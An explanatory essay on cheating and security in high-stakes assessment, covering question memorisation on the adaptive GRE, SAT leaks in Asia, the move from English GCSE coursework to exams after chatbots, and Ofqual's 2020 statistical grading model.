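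People who take an adaptive test answer different questions, so an examiner can compare them only by knowing the difficulty of each question in advance. ETS estimates this by trying out new questions on real candidates, in sections that don't count towards the score. It also needs good questions on every topic at every level of ability. *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools* (Stocking, 1994) examined five working pools of questions and found that a pool the size of six to eight paper tests was adequate. That many paper tests would last up to two years at four sittings a year, so ETS could not discard a pool after one day's use.

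Adaptive selection also concentrates the reuse. The software always picks the most informative question, so it shows some questions often and others hardly at all. If each candidate answers 30 questions from a stock of 400, and the software uses all 400 equally, each question reaches 7.5% of candidates and two candidates share about two questions on average. If the software relies on the best 100 instead, each of those reaches 30% of candidates and two candidates share about nine. The opening questions are especially exposed, because the software chooses them before it has any information about the candidate. Hendrickson (2025), in *Multi stage Testing*, describes a student who memorises the first few questions of an adaptive biology exam for a friend who will take it later.

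### Kaplan sends its staff to take the test

*ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, quotes two ETS test developers who warned a year before the launch that candidates might memorise parts of the question stock and pool what they knew. At a New York State Senate committee hearing on computerised tests in May 1994, ETS assured the committee that the GRE used many stocks of questions at once. In fact, ETS had been using a single stock since November 1993, and it switched to a second one in October 1994.

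The best account of what happened next is a federal judge's opinion, Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. Kaplan, the world's largest test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the computer GRE in the second half of 1994. The first few went in August to learn what the test was like. Three more went in October and November, and their lists of remembered questions overlapped so much that Kaplan sent another 15 to take the test in different parts of the country. The company compiled a list of about 200 questions from what the employees remembered.

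Kaplan told ETS that its staff had gathered 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If both figures are right, the stock held only about 250 to 290 questions. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, told the newspaper, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions."

Kaplan gave the list only to ETS. Within days, ETS announced that it would suspend the computer test for the last week of December. It then offered the test for only three weeks in January and two or three weeks a month until August, while it rotated its stocks of questions and hurried to build new ones. ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Viadero (1998) reported that Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise ETS's questions again.

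The two sides disagreed about how easily an ordinary student could have done the same. Kaplan's GRE director told reporters that his staff had done nothing a normal student couldn't do. Motz found this hard to reconcile with an organised, nationwide effort. He thought a court might conclude that Kaplan had exaggerated the danger to delay computer tests until it had a good course to sell for them. An ETS spokesman told The Daily Pennsylvanian that there was "no chance" that students could have cheated by memorising earlier questions. But Cole admitted in her deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. Her admission is better evidence than either side's statements to the press because it went against her own organisation's case.

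### How quickly memories add up

The number of people who share questions greatly affects how much of a test's question stock they can recover. Suppose the stock has 400 questions and each test taker remembers five at random. The chance that one person does not remember a particular question is 395/400, or 0.9875. The chance that none of 20 people remembers it is 0.9875²⁰, or about 0.78, so together they recover about 22% of the stock. With 200 people, the chance that nobody remembers it falls to about 0.08, and they recover about 92%.

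| Questions in the stock | People who each remember 5 | Share recovered | Questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 22% | 89 |
| 400 | 200 | 92% | 368 |
| 800 | 200 | 71% | 572 |
| 1,600 | 200 | 47% | 744 |

A later candidate who could answer half the questions unaided, and who learned the whole list, would know the answers to 61% of the questions if the list covered 22% of the stock, and 96% if it covered 92%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that has memorised part of a benchmark. An adaptive test would give the candidate harder questions after correct answers, but the list would cover many of those too.

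Candidates keep recalling the most frequently shown questions rather than a random sample, so the list grows more slowly than in the table. But those are also the questions the next candidate is most likely to see.

Kaplan's staff must have remembered far more than five questions each. About 18 of them took the test after the second stock of questions came into use. To recover three-quarters of that stock, each would have needed to remember about 20 questions, if those were a random selection. Few students could remember that many, which supports Motz's doubts. But 200 people with ordinary memories could recover more questions than Kaplan's 18 did, if they had somewhere to pool what they remembered.

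### Websites and the return to paper in 2002

ETS had planned to make the GRE computer-only in 1997 but postponed the change by two years. Kaplan said its research had caused the delay, while ETS said it wanted to give candidates more flexibility. From 1999, the GRE was available only on computer (Education Week, 1999). Candidates in China and South Korea were soon posting questions they remembered, with answers, on public websites.

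The first sign of trouble was complaints from graduate deans that some applicants' verbal scores did not match their English. ETS investigated for a year at the request of the GRE Board, the group of deans that sets policy for the test. The board's chairwoman told CBS News, in *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, that of the 40 countries examined, only China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea showed a significant rise in scores.

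The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* reported that the average verbal score rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. Government Technology reported that scores on the quantitative and analytical parts did not rise sharply.

This is good evidence that something had gone wrong in those places, because an easier test would have raised scores everywhere. A rise in verbal scores alone also fits the explanation, since the verbal part included antonyms and analogies, which are short and easy to memorise. However, ETS didn't say when the scores started to rise, and better teaching or a change in who took the test could account for some of the increase.

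If leaked questions caused the whole rise in China, the average gain can be used to calculate the minimum share of candidates who benefited, though not who they were. Scores run from 200 to 800, so nobody can gain more than 600 points. Even if everyone who benefited went from the lowest possible score to the highest, they must have made up at least one in six Chinese candidates. With a more plausible gain of 200 points each, they would have made up half.

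ETS announced its response in a press release on 6 August 2002, which CERNET, China's education and research network, reprinted on its website in *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002). From 1 October the four places would return to a paper test, with sittings in November 2002 and March 2003, and ETS would use each version only once. The change affected more than 55,000 candidates a year. The computer test continued everywhere else, although anyone in the United States who read Chinese or Korean could open the same websites. John Yopp, the ETS vice president in charge, said ETS would not withdraw the computer test in other countries without similar evidence of widespread cheating.

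### Was it fair to honest candidates?

Many Chinese students felt that ETS had branded them all as cheats. One told the South China Morning Post, in *Students angry at US test changes*, that most people studied for themselves and that there was no convincing evidence of a problem. Another said that people who had prepared for the computer test would have to take the November paper underprepared or delay their applications by a year.

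Scores rose so much that it is hard to believe only a few people had used the websites. But even if half of the candidates had used them, the other half had done nothing wrong, and they too lost a test that had run six days a week and got two dates in its place. ETS replied that the leaks had already harmed honest candidates, because universities no longer believed anyone's scores. That is a reasonable defence of the new test, since a paper with new questions gave honest students in Beijing scores that universities could trust.

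This is a weaker defence of offering so few dates. ETS, not the candidates in Beijing, chose to reuse questions almost every day, and it had known since 1994 that a determined group could exploit this. ETS went further with a separate GRE subject test in computer science. According to an Associated Press story reposted in *GRE(CS) cancelled*, it cancelled the November 2002 sitting worldwide and then barred candidates in China and India from the December one. Honest candidates who lost a sitting this way did not even get a more secure test in exchange.

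The restrictions also favoured people with money. Reuters (2011) interviewed Chinese students who had flown to other Asian countries to take the computer version. One studied shared questions, took the test in Vietnam and got a nearly perfect score.

### What the defences cost

ETS could have tried to catch individual cheats, for example by comparing a candidate's answers on old questions with their answers on new ones of the same difficulty. Someone who gets nearly all the old ones right, very quickly, and half the new ones wrong has probably seen the old ones before. After Kaplan's experiment, ETS studied how to detect such patterns.

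But statistical detection flags some innocent people. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of honest candidates would flag 550 people if all 55,000 candidates in the affected places were honest. A stricter threshold would flag fewer of them but miss more cheats. Cheats can also adapt. Reuters found that organisers of one online network were telling members to make five deliberate mistakes so that their scores would not attract attention.

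Other defences make the leaked questions less useful. A testing body can limit how often each question appears (its "item exposure") by having the software choose questions partly at random. The program still finds the most informative question, but shows it only with a set probability and otherwise moves to the next best. Questions that would come up most often get the lowest probability. If each question can be shown to at most 10% of candidates, a 30-question test needs at least 300 questions in regular use.

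Limiting how often popular questions are used makes the test less efficient. By the information formula, a question one unit of ability easier or harder than the ideal gives about 0.20 units of information instead of 0.25, so a test of such questions would need to be about 27% longer to be equally precise. The limit also does not guarantee that the software will use neglected questions. *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing* (Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden, 2002) treats the overexposure and underexposure of questions as one of the main problems of adaptive testing.

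Stocking recommended keeping several stocks and choosing one at random when each candidate starts. If the 200 people in the invented example were spread over four stocks of 400 questions each, they would recover about 47% of each stock instead of 92% of one. A testing body can also rotate the stocks over time, so that questions shared one month are out of use the next. Either way, it has to write and try out four times as many questions, and the stocks have to be equally good. Rotation fails if a stock comes back into use while people still have the old lists.

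The surest defence is to use every question only once, as ETS did with the paper tests in East Asia. By 2005 it planned to do so everywhere.

### The redesign that ETS cancelled

ETS announced what would have been the largest change in the GRE's history. Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test* (2005) described a test that would begin at the same moment around the world on 29 dates a year. It would no longer be adaptive, so every candidate on a given date would answer the same questions, which ETS would never reuse. The test would take more than four hours instead of two and a half.

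If a test never uses a question twice, lists of old questions are useless. But if everyone gets the same questions, candidates who finish in Beijing before the test begins in New York could send the whole test to candidates there. A simultaneous start prevents this, but in summer, 9 a.m. in New York is 9 p.m. in Beijing.

ETS first planned to launch the new GRE in October 2006, then postponed it to the autumn of 2007. Doshi (2007), in *Educational Testing Service cancels plans to revise GRE*, reported that ETS had dropped the plan on 2 April. By then, the number of planned test dates had risen to 35. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reported that four years and $12 million had been spent on the revision.

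The obstacle was finding enough places for candidates to take the test. About 500,000 people took the GRE each year, or about 2,000 a day over the 250 or so days on which the existing test ran. The new exam's 35 dates would have raised the average to more than 14,000 a day, with higher numbers in the autumn, when many people apply to graduate schools. ETS had opened 3,200 test centres for the new exam and was preparing 1,800 more, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Test Service Revokes GRE Changes* (2007), but it still could not promise everyone a place that autumn.

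FairTest told Diverse that ETS had a habit of rushing out computerised exams before they were ready. The cancellation is some evidence for that, since ETS could have predicted how many seats it would need. But going ahead would have been worse, because some applicants would have had no GRE score to send to universities. ETS kept the old adaptive test, which reused questions, for another four years.

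### Adaptive by section, 2011

In August 2011 ETS launched a version of the GRE that still ran on most days but adapted only once in each subject. The verbal and quantitative parts each have two sections of 20 questions. Everyone starts with a section of average difficulty, and the software then gives them an easy, medium or hard second section depending on how they did. Roughly a third of candidates get each. The score takes the difficulty into account. In an example from Wendler and Bridgeman, 20 correct answers out of 40 give a score of 146, 149 or 153 on the new scale of 130 to 170, depending on the second section.

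ETS assembles each first section in advance with its three possible second sections, which lets it check the whole set before candidates see it. It can also limit how many questions one set shares with another and rotate the sets quickly. In 2012 it used hundreds of sets. ETS also removed the antonym and analogy questions. Candidates could now go back and change answers within a section, which the old software did not allow.

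This was a compromise between security and cost. A comparison of test designs in the same ETS history rates the security of tests that adapt by section as medium, and that of tests that adapt after every question as medium to high, probably because two people who get the same set and the same second section see the same 40 questions. But the history also rates the new type as cheaper and needing fewer questions. With the old test, ETS had found it increasingly costly to limit how often each question appeared while still measuring everyone equally well.

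Shortly before the launch, Reuters found that sharing questions had become routine. Chinese candidates called it *ji jing*, or "computer experience". Volunteers ran chatrooms, assigned morning test-takers particular questions to remember, and published an edited list with answers by the end of the day. The computer GRE returned to China on 6 August 2011, nearly nine years after ETS withdrew it and almost seventeen years after Kaplan showed ETS the problem.

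### The SAT leaks abroad and goes digital

ETS was also the College Board's security contractor for the SAT, a paper test whose questions leaked for years. The College Board routinely gave a test in the United States and then reused it abroad. Test-preparation companies in Asia collected the questions from the American sitting, so some of their students had seen the entire exam before they took it. The paper GRE had avoided this problem in 2002 because ETS used each version only once.

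Reuters' *How Asian Test Prep Companies Exposed the New SAT* reports that the College Board cancelled the SAT throughout South Korea in May 2013, the first time it had cancelled the test across a country for security reasons. It then found that half of the tests in its inventory had leaked at least in part. It offered the SAT on fewer dates in South Korea but kept reusing tests. In October 2015 it gave a test in China and elsewhere after an informant had sent ETS photographs of what he said was that test. In January 2016 it cancelled a sitting in mainland China and Macau but went ahead elsewhere in Asia. Education Week (2016) reported that Reuters had found eight occasions since late 2013 when material circulated online before an SAT in Asia.

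The College Board again cut the number of overseas test dates in 2017. It did not promise to stop reusing American tests abroad, according to THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017). The complaints then spread to the United States. Education Week (2018) covered a lawsuit by a father who said that test-preparation companies' clients had been able to practise on questions that later appeared in that August's SAT.

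The digital SAT replaced the shared booklet with a different set of questions for each candidate. College Board says in *The SAT Still Measures What Matters* that this makes the exam "more secure than ever". Candidates still take it in a supervised room at a scheduled time, and the software stops them from opening anything else on their laptops.

But a test can be unique without containing any new questions. If the software drew 40 questions at random from a stock of 400, it would almost never produce the same test twice, but any two candidates would still share about four questions. One candidate's list would help the next much less than a stolen booklet did, but combined lists from many candidates would cover more and more of the stock, as they did for the GRE. Currier (2026), in *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT*, reposted a New York Times report that websites in China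 were selling what appeared to be recent digital SAT questions.

The College Board continued its move to digital exams in 2025, when it switched 28 of its 36 Advanced Placement exams to digital or partly digital formats. Mullich (2026), in *College Board*, gives concern about leaked paper exams as one reason. Digital exams depend on the security of the organisation's own computers. In November 2026 the College Board disclosed that intruders, apparently using advanced AI tools, had got into some of its account systems. College Board (2026) said it had no evidence of improper access to its test content, and that the SAT on 5 December would go ahead.

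## Coursework in England after the internet and after chatbots

Fresh questions could protect the GRE because supervisors still watched candidates answer them. English pupils, however, did much of their GCSE coursework at home over several weeks, and it counted towards their grades at sixteen. They could copy essays from the internet and, later, ask a chatbot to write new ones. England's regulators first moved the work into the classroom and then replaced it with exams in most subjects.

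### What coursework measured

GCSEs had included coursework since the first exams in 1988. By 2005 it was part of nine-tenths of them, according to *A review of GCE and GCSE coursework arrangements* (2005) by the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), which regulated exams in England before Ofqual. In the most popular history course, pupils wrote two assignments, totalling 2,500 to 3,000 words, for a quarter of the marks. Geography pupils collected data on a field trip and wrote it up. In design and technology, one project to design and make a product carried 60% of the marks.

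A timed exam can't fully measure a construct that includes research and redrafting. In two hours a candidate can explain the causes of a war, but can't search for sources, find a gap in them and rewrite a weak argument a week later. QCA's *A review of GCSE coursework* (2006) adds that exam candidates normally work alone and that examiners tend to see only the finished product.

English went furthest in replacing exams with coursework. By the early 1990s about two-thirds of sixteen-year-olds took an English GCSE with no exam, according to Cambridge Assessment's *Coursework radical solutions in demanding times*. The government then cut coursework to 40% of the marks, and the share of candidates with a grade C or better rose only from 57.0% in 1993 to 58.4% in 1994. QCA concluded that a future cut might have little effect on overall results. But exam boards choose the grade boundaries each year,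 so overall results can stay steady even if there are large changes in which pupils get the good grades.

Teachers marked the coursework using the exam board's criteria. A moderator working for the board then re-marked a sample, typically the work of 10 to 20 pupils. For work marked out of 100, the board accepted the school's marks as long as each sampled mark was within six of the moderator's. Otherwise it could adjust the school's marks, including those of pupils outside the sample. Most schools whose marks were accepted were within one mark of the moderator.

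These checks showed whether an essay deserved its mark but not who had written it, so the board relied on the pupil and the teacher to confirm that the work was the pupil's own.

### Copying and help at home

For its 2005 review, QCA collected about 1,700 questionnaires from teachers, interviewed 460 candidates at nine schools and colleges, and commissioned a telephone survey of 400 parents. Of the candidates interviewed, 93% had the internet at home. At least ten popular websites supplied coursework, some of it free and some written to order. Some candidates admitted trying to download work but were less willing to say they had handed it in. Others had used coursework by a friend or sibling.

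Exam boards investigated 3,500 allegations of malpractice in 2004, not all of them about coursework. This figure is a poor measure of copying because it depends on what teachers noticed and leaves out cases that schools caught before submitting marks and dealt with internally. Teachers found internet copying easier to spot than copying between classmates, especially when a weak pupil handed in unusually good work, but strong pupils who copied were harder to catch.

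Of the parents surveyed, 63% had helped with GCSE coursework, usually innocently, by giving advice, finding sources or checking spelling. But 5% said they had drafted some of it themselves. That is only about 20 parents, though the same rate would mean one or two pupils in a class of 30, and it may be an underestimate because some parents probably didn't admit to it.

Teachers helped too. The rules required them to record any help they gave individual pupils, but only 15% did. Many gave the whole class a template for the essay, which could produce what the review called "coursework cloning". A pupil's mark therefore depended partly on what help the teacher thought was reasonable.

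The review asked teachers whether coursework was a valid and reliable method of assessment. In English, 165 of 191 said yes, compared with 54 of 173 in mathematics, where 108 said no. Mathematics teachers complained that pupils could get formulae and answers from the internet, and that an older brother or sister could easily do the whole task. Mathematics was also the GCSE subject in which parents helped most.

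QCA decided that the benefits of coursework generally outweighed the drawbacks. It set up a task force on checking authorship, asked a professor to advise on detecting internet plagiarism, and promised guidance for parents on how much help they could give.

### What 700 heads of department thought

The 2006 review was instead meant to help plan the GCSEs that schools would teach from 2009. The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 100 heads of department in each of seven subjects, and 82% of them disagreed that their students made "too much use" of the internet for coursework.

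In response to a more direct question, 31% of teachers agreed that internet use made it hard to confirm that work was the student's own, as did 54% of religious studies teachers. The 82% figure therefore doesn't mean that this many teachers thought their students weren't copying from the internet. The survey also left out mathematics and science, where teachers had expressed the most doubt about coursework a year earlier.

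Three-quarters of the heads said their own students did coursework without outside help, but 58% thought candidates in some schools could gain an unfair advantage. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the parents' survey, even if many teachers wouldn't count a spelling check as help. Teachers can't see pupils working at home, so their confidence is weak evidence of whether pupils get help there.

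When GCSEs began, there were no league tables of schools' results, no exam targets, and no link between results and teachers' pay. By 2006 there were all three, and QCA also thought it "likely" that teacher-marked work had become less valid as a result. Its statistics from the year before gave this little support. They showed no sign that schools were marking as generously as the six-mark tolerance allowed, and no consistent rise in coursework grades. However, comparing teachers' marks with moderators' can't detect extra help that a pupil received before handing in the work.

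Mathematics was the first subject to lose coursework, in courses taught from September 2007. QCA recommended that the new GCSEs in nine areas, including history, geography, English literature and foreign languages, drop coursework that teachers both set and marked. Art, music and physical education would keep work marked by teachers.

Exams were the obvious replacement for coursework, but they cost more. In QCA's example, a school enters 200 candidates for English literature. With coursework, the board pays a moderator to look at no more than 20 pieces, at perhaps twice the fee for marking an exam script, or 40 script fees in total. With an exam, it pays 200 script fees. Switching to exams would also have added half a million scripts a year in that subject and required more than 1,000 extra examiners. QCA looked for an option between coursework and exams.

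### Coursework under supervision

Schools began teaching GCSEs with "controlled assessment" in most subjects in September 2009, and in English a year later, according to the Department for Education (DfE). Ofqual's *Review of Controlled Assessment in GCSEs* (2013) sets out the rules, which divided the work into three stages (setting the task, doing it and marking it) and specified how strict the controls should be at each. Controlled assessment had to count for 0%, 25% or 60% of the marks in each subject.

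| | Typical coursework | Controlled assessment in history | Written exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Teacher | Exam board, with tight control | Exam board |
| Research | At home or school | Limited supervision | None |
| Writing | Largely unsupervised | Supervised in class | Supervised in an exam hall |
| Marking | Teacher, with a sample checked | Teacher, with a sample checked | Exam board |

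A history pupil could still read, take notes and discuss the research with classmates. But the pupil then had to write the answer in a supervised classroom, so a parent could no longer draft it.

Teachers were somewhat more confident in the authenticity of students' work under controlled assessment. Crisp and Green (2012), in *The effects of the change from coursework to controlled assessment in GCSEs*, surveyed 346 teachers in six subjects, and most thought the risk of plagiarism had fallen or stayed the same. Ofqual's later call for evidence drew 510 responses, in which 39% said controlled assessment had made them more confident that work was the student's own and 21% said less confident. People with strong complaints were probably more likely to reply, so the true balance may have been more favourable.

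Cambridge Assessment's *Teachers like internal assessment but Controlled Assessment is flawed* (2012), a summary of the 346-teacher study, judged that controlled assessment did more harm than good. Schools lost teaching time, struggled to find enough computers, and had to arrange new sessions for absent pupils. About 60% of the teachers thought the change to controlled assessment had affected the knowledge and skills pupils learned. Even so, more than 70% thought it important to keep some form of assessment within the school.

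### Learning the answer by heart

Foreign languages showed the main weakness of the new system, which was that supervisors could see who wrote out the work but not who had composed it. A pupil could write a French composition at home, or get someone else to write it, then memorise it and reproduce it in class. One teacher told researchers working for Ofqual that "it's testing their ability to learn French", not to write it. A teacher also worried that pupils might recite someone else's text in speaking tasks.

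Only 55% of French teachers thought controlled assessment gave a fair picture of student performance, against an average of 75% across nine subjects.

The rules were also hard to apply consistently. Pupils could sometimes bring notes to the writing session but not an essay plan, and schools disagreed about where notes ended and a plan began. Teachers could not intervene once a session had started, and one asked online whether this meant they also couldn't speak to pupils beforehand in the corridor or the dining hall.

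Worse, under the controls, the assessments no longer tested some of the skills that had justified coursework. English literature pupils had too little time and feedback to redraft properly. In science, pupils often collected data as a group, sometimes led by the most able pupil. Schools also rehearsed experiments so similar to the assessed one that the assessment largely tested memory. In some subjects, controlled assessment had come to resemble an extra exam that teachers had to run and mark.

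The pressure from league tables, which QCA had only suspected in 2006, was clear in English in 2012. Controlled assessment carried 60% of the marks, and many pupils had sat the written paper early, so their schools already knew the result. If a pupil needed 60 marks out of 100 for a grade C and had scored 22 out of 40 on the paper, the teacher could work out that the pupil needed 38 out of 60 on the controlled assessment. Ofqual found widespread over-marking, and the pattern of marks strongly suggested that many teachers had made this kind of calculation. In speaking tests, moderators often had no recording to check.

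Teacher-marked work was also poor at separating stronger candidates from weaker ones, because the marks bunched near the top. In an older English GCSE from the exam board AQA, 71% of lower-tier candidates got a C for speaking and listening coursework and 56% got one for written coursework, but only 5% got one on the written papers. Most of the difference between candidates' overall results therefore came from the exam. Ofqual found that controlled assessment had reduced this imbalance in English but had not removed it.

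### The return to exams

In 2013 Ofqual decided that the reformed GCSEs should be assessed by exam except where an exam could not validly test something essential to the subject. It added that schools should teach some essential skills even if nobody could reliably grade them. If pupils must learn to redraft an essay but earn no marks for it, something other than the exam has to make sure they do it.

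Art, drama and music needed more than a written paper. Ofqual put history among the subjects that seemed suitable for exams alone, although its own comparison of pupils' work had found that controlled assessment best tested how well pupils communicated historical arguments. It was prepared to lose some validity in history to get marks that schools could not influence so easily.

English GCSE became exam-only. OCR's *New look GCSEs* says that in many English departments, Year 10 (ages 14 to 15) had become the "Year of the Controlled Assessment". Pupils received the first results from the new English exams in August 2017. Science GCSEs also dropped controlled assessment and tested practical work through questions in the written papers.

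### Chatbots and the coursework that survived

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most GCSE marks were therefore already safe from it. Some A-levels, including history and English, still had coursework. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the exam boards, issued its first rules on AI in the spring of 2023. Booth reported in *ChatGPT* that these rules required schools to have students do some of their coursework in class "under direct supervision". This brought back part of controlled assessment, but each school could decide how much work to supervise.

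JCQ still allows internet access during the research or writing of some assessments, so schools can't rely on keeping students offline. A later version of its guidance added examples from real malpractice cases. The regulator's head, Ian Bauckham, warned in Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) that students who did not disclose AI help could lose a whole GCSE or A-level.

Ofqual's April 2026 advice note, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, left exam boards to work out where AI put their assessments at risk and whether their safeguards still worked. By November, Ofqual had concluded that some assessments themselves had to change.

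### Can a marker tell?

The plagiarism software universities used in 2005 looked for passages that matched other texts. This works well on a downloaded essay, but a chatbot writes a new essay each time, so there may be no original to find. Newer software tries to detect machine-written text from its style, but like the statistical checks on GRE answers, it can flag honest students.

Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones. These figures are invented and generous to the detector. It would flag 80 chatbot essays and 18 honest ones, so nearly one in five of the accused students would be innocent. It would also miss 20 chatbot essays. An exam board can't take away someone's A-level on that evidence alone.

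Teachers have the advantage of knowing their students. Those in the 2005 review checked authorship by looking at early drafts, asking students questions about their work, or setting another essay. Drafts are less useful now because a chatbot can write those too. Questioning can expose a student who doesn't understand the essay, but one who has studied it carefully may pass, much as the French pupils could recite a text by someone else. A second essay is still a good check if the student writes it in class, though this is close to running an exam.

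The official *Senior leadership team briefing pack* on AI and coursework, written for heads and their deputies, describes detecting misuse as "a challenging issue". Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent in November, goes further, telling exam boards that it is increasingly difficult to establish reliably whether unsupervised work, particularly extended writing, is entirely the student's own. The letter cites reports from teachers and boards but gives no figures for how often students misuse AI or how often markers miss it. Its case is still convincing, because a board needs positive grounds to believe that a student wrote an essay before awarding marks for it.

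### The proposals of November 2026

Ofqual said in the same letter that it would soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and all three A-level English subjects. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) had reported in July that written coursework would face "far more scrutiny" in reformed qualifications.

The plans for GCSEs are more advanced. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026), published for consultation on 30 November, covers the first subjects that schools will teach in a new form from September 2029. Only art and design would have no exam. English language would keep a separate assessment of spoken language, and Ofqual is considering whether this should count towards the grade again. Computing, English literature, geography, mathematics, natural history and the sciences would rely on exams alone.

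The exams would cover some skills once assessed through coursework. Questions on practical skills would carry 20% of the marks in science, and questions on fieldwork would carry 20% in natural history. These questions can test whether a pupil understands how to measure the speed of a river, but not whether the pupil can carry out the measurement.

Ofqual also wants the exams to be shorter. According to Ofqual (2026), the limits on exam time would save a typical pupil two and a half to three hours in total if they applied to every subject. Shorter exams may be less precise, although Ofqual says the new exams would remain valid and reliable.

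The exam boards want to keep some coursework. JCQ argues that it lets students show skills that exams can't assess. Exam halls aren't completely safe from AI either. Bauckham's November letter also warned about wearable devices with built-in AI, and told the boards to make sure invigilators could recognise them by summer 2027.

### Fairer grades or a narrower education?

The argument that exams are fairer than controlled assessment rests mainly on what happened in English in 2012. Two equally good pupils could get different grades because one's teacher had marked honestly and the other's had worked backwards from a grade C. *Why we shouldn't mourn the loss of controlled assessment*, by Blake, a former history teacher, calls the system an "unpleasant ethical challenge" for the profession. An English teacher writing in *For the first time, this GCSE results day we will have results* (Tes, 2017)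 thought the new exams came close to a level playing field.

Coursework didn't reliably help weaker pupils either. In QCA's 2005 figures for GCSE mathematics, candidates in the lowest tier had done worse on coursework than in the exams, while those in the higher tiers had done better. Exams still favour pupils whose parents can pay for a tutor, but those pupils have to learn something from the tutor to benefit, which they don't when a parent drafts their coursework.

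Those who think the reforms narrowed education have a strong argument about writing and research. In a 2011 survey for Ofqual, 79% of English literature teachers said controlled assessment tested different skills from the final exams. OCR told the 2013 review of repeated complaints at its history forum that students reached the next stage of their education unprepared for independent research.

In science, however, teachers surveyed by OCR said that the reformed courses allowed a wider range of practical work (Leech, 2020). Their classes no longer had to rehearse the few experiments that counted towards grades. Several organisations had feared that schools would do fewer experiments once nobody graded them. The survey did not measure what pupils could do, and science exams still include questions about practical work, whereas history exams have no equivalent for an essay that takes six weeks.

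On this evidence, the reform was probably right for most written GCSE coursework, where teachers were under the most pressure and controlled assessment had already removed much of the research and redrafting. A-level history is a harder case because many of its students are about to start degrees that require long essays, and coursework is the part of the A-level that tests whether they can write them. Universities will know less about that ability if Ofqual removes the coursework, but if it stays unsupervised, the mark they see may be for an essay that a chatbot wrote.

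## University admissions without the usual exam results, 2020–2026

By 2020, exams had replaced most coursework in England, and schools had to bring candidates together to hold them. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's GCSEs and A-levels to slow the spread of COVID-19. The College Board paused the SAT that spring and did not move it to candidates' homes, although the Law School Admission Council did so with the LSAT.

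English universities mostly offer places on condition that applicants get particular A-level grades, so they still needed grades to choose their students, and Ofqual tried to reconstruct them from other evidence. American colleges already considered school grades, essays and recommendations alongside test scores, and most let applicants leave the scores out.

### Why teachers' grades came out too high

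Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each exam. Using those grades unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or better from 51% to 65%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published on A-level results day.

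Even honest teachers could submit too many high grades. Suppose a teacher has ten pupils, each with a 60% chance of an A and a 40% chance of a B. The most likely grade for each pupil is an A, so the teacher submits ten As, although only about six pupils would have got one. If the chances were reversed, the same rule would produce too few As, but teachers tended to give pupils the benefit of the doubt. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

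Some schools also graded more generously than others, so using the teachers' grades would have penalised pupils whose teachers were strict. Ofqual therefore asked teachers to rank their pupils in each subject as well. Research suggests that people are better at judging who is stronger than exactly how strong someone is. The statistical model kept each school's ranking and worked out separately how many of each grade the school should get.

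### How the model turned a ranking into grades

Ofqual illustrates the method with a school that had 89 candidates in one A-level subject from 2017 to 2019, of whom 38 (42.7%) got a B or better. The model started from that figure and estimated whether the 35 candidates in 2020 were stronger or weaker than the earlier candidates.

To find out, it used their GCSE results. Nationally, 94.5% of pupils in the top tenth by GCSE results had got at least a B in the subject, compared with 26.3% of those in the fifth tenth. If the school's earlier pupils had done as well as pupils with similar GCSEs elsewhere, 38.3% would have got at least a B. The same calculation for the 2020 pupils gave 43.7%, so the 2020 group looked 5.4 percentage points stronger.

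Some pupils had no GCSE results on record, so the model did not count the whole difference. It had records for 31 of the 35 pupils in 2020, or 89%, and for a higher share of the earlier ones, and it used the lower of the two shares. The formula is

P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the school's past share at a given grade or better, p and q are the shares that GCSE results predict for the past and present pupils, and r is the share of pupils with records. For a B or better, this gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. Ofqual did the same for every other grade and then gave out the grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.

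| Grade | Predicted share at this grade or better | Pupils who got the grade, by rank |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 22.7% | 4–8 |
| B | 47.5% | 9–17 |
| C | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U (ungraded) | 100% | 35 |

These grades were provisional, because Ofqual also wanted the national results in each subject to match predictions. The model gave each grade a band of 100 notional marks, with B starting at 400, and spread each school's pupils across the bands. The pupil ranked 17th in the example got a B only because 16.6 (47.5% of 35) was rounded up to 17, so this pupil had about 401 marks. The exam boards then set national grade boundaries to produce the predicted results. If they had raised the B boundary to 402, this pupil would have got a C.

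This calculation did not use the grades the teacher had submitted. Four of the school's earlier pupils had failed, so the model predicted about one failure in 2020, and the pupil at the bottom of the list got a U even if the teacher had submitted a C. Similarly, if a school had produced no A* in three years and its intake had not improved, its best pupil could get one only if the national adjustment happened to lift them over the boundary.

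### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Past results predict little about a small class. In a class of four, each pupil accounts for 25% of the results, and one unusually good year greatly changes the school's record. Ofqual decided that teachers' grades, though generous, were better evidence in such cases.

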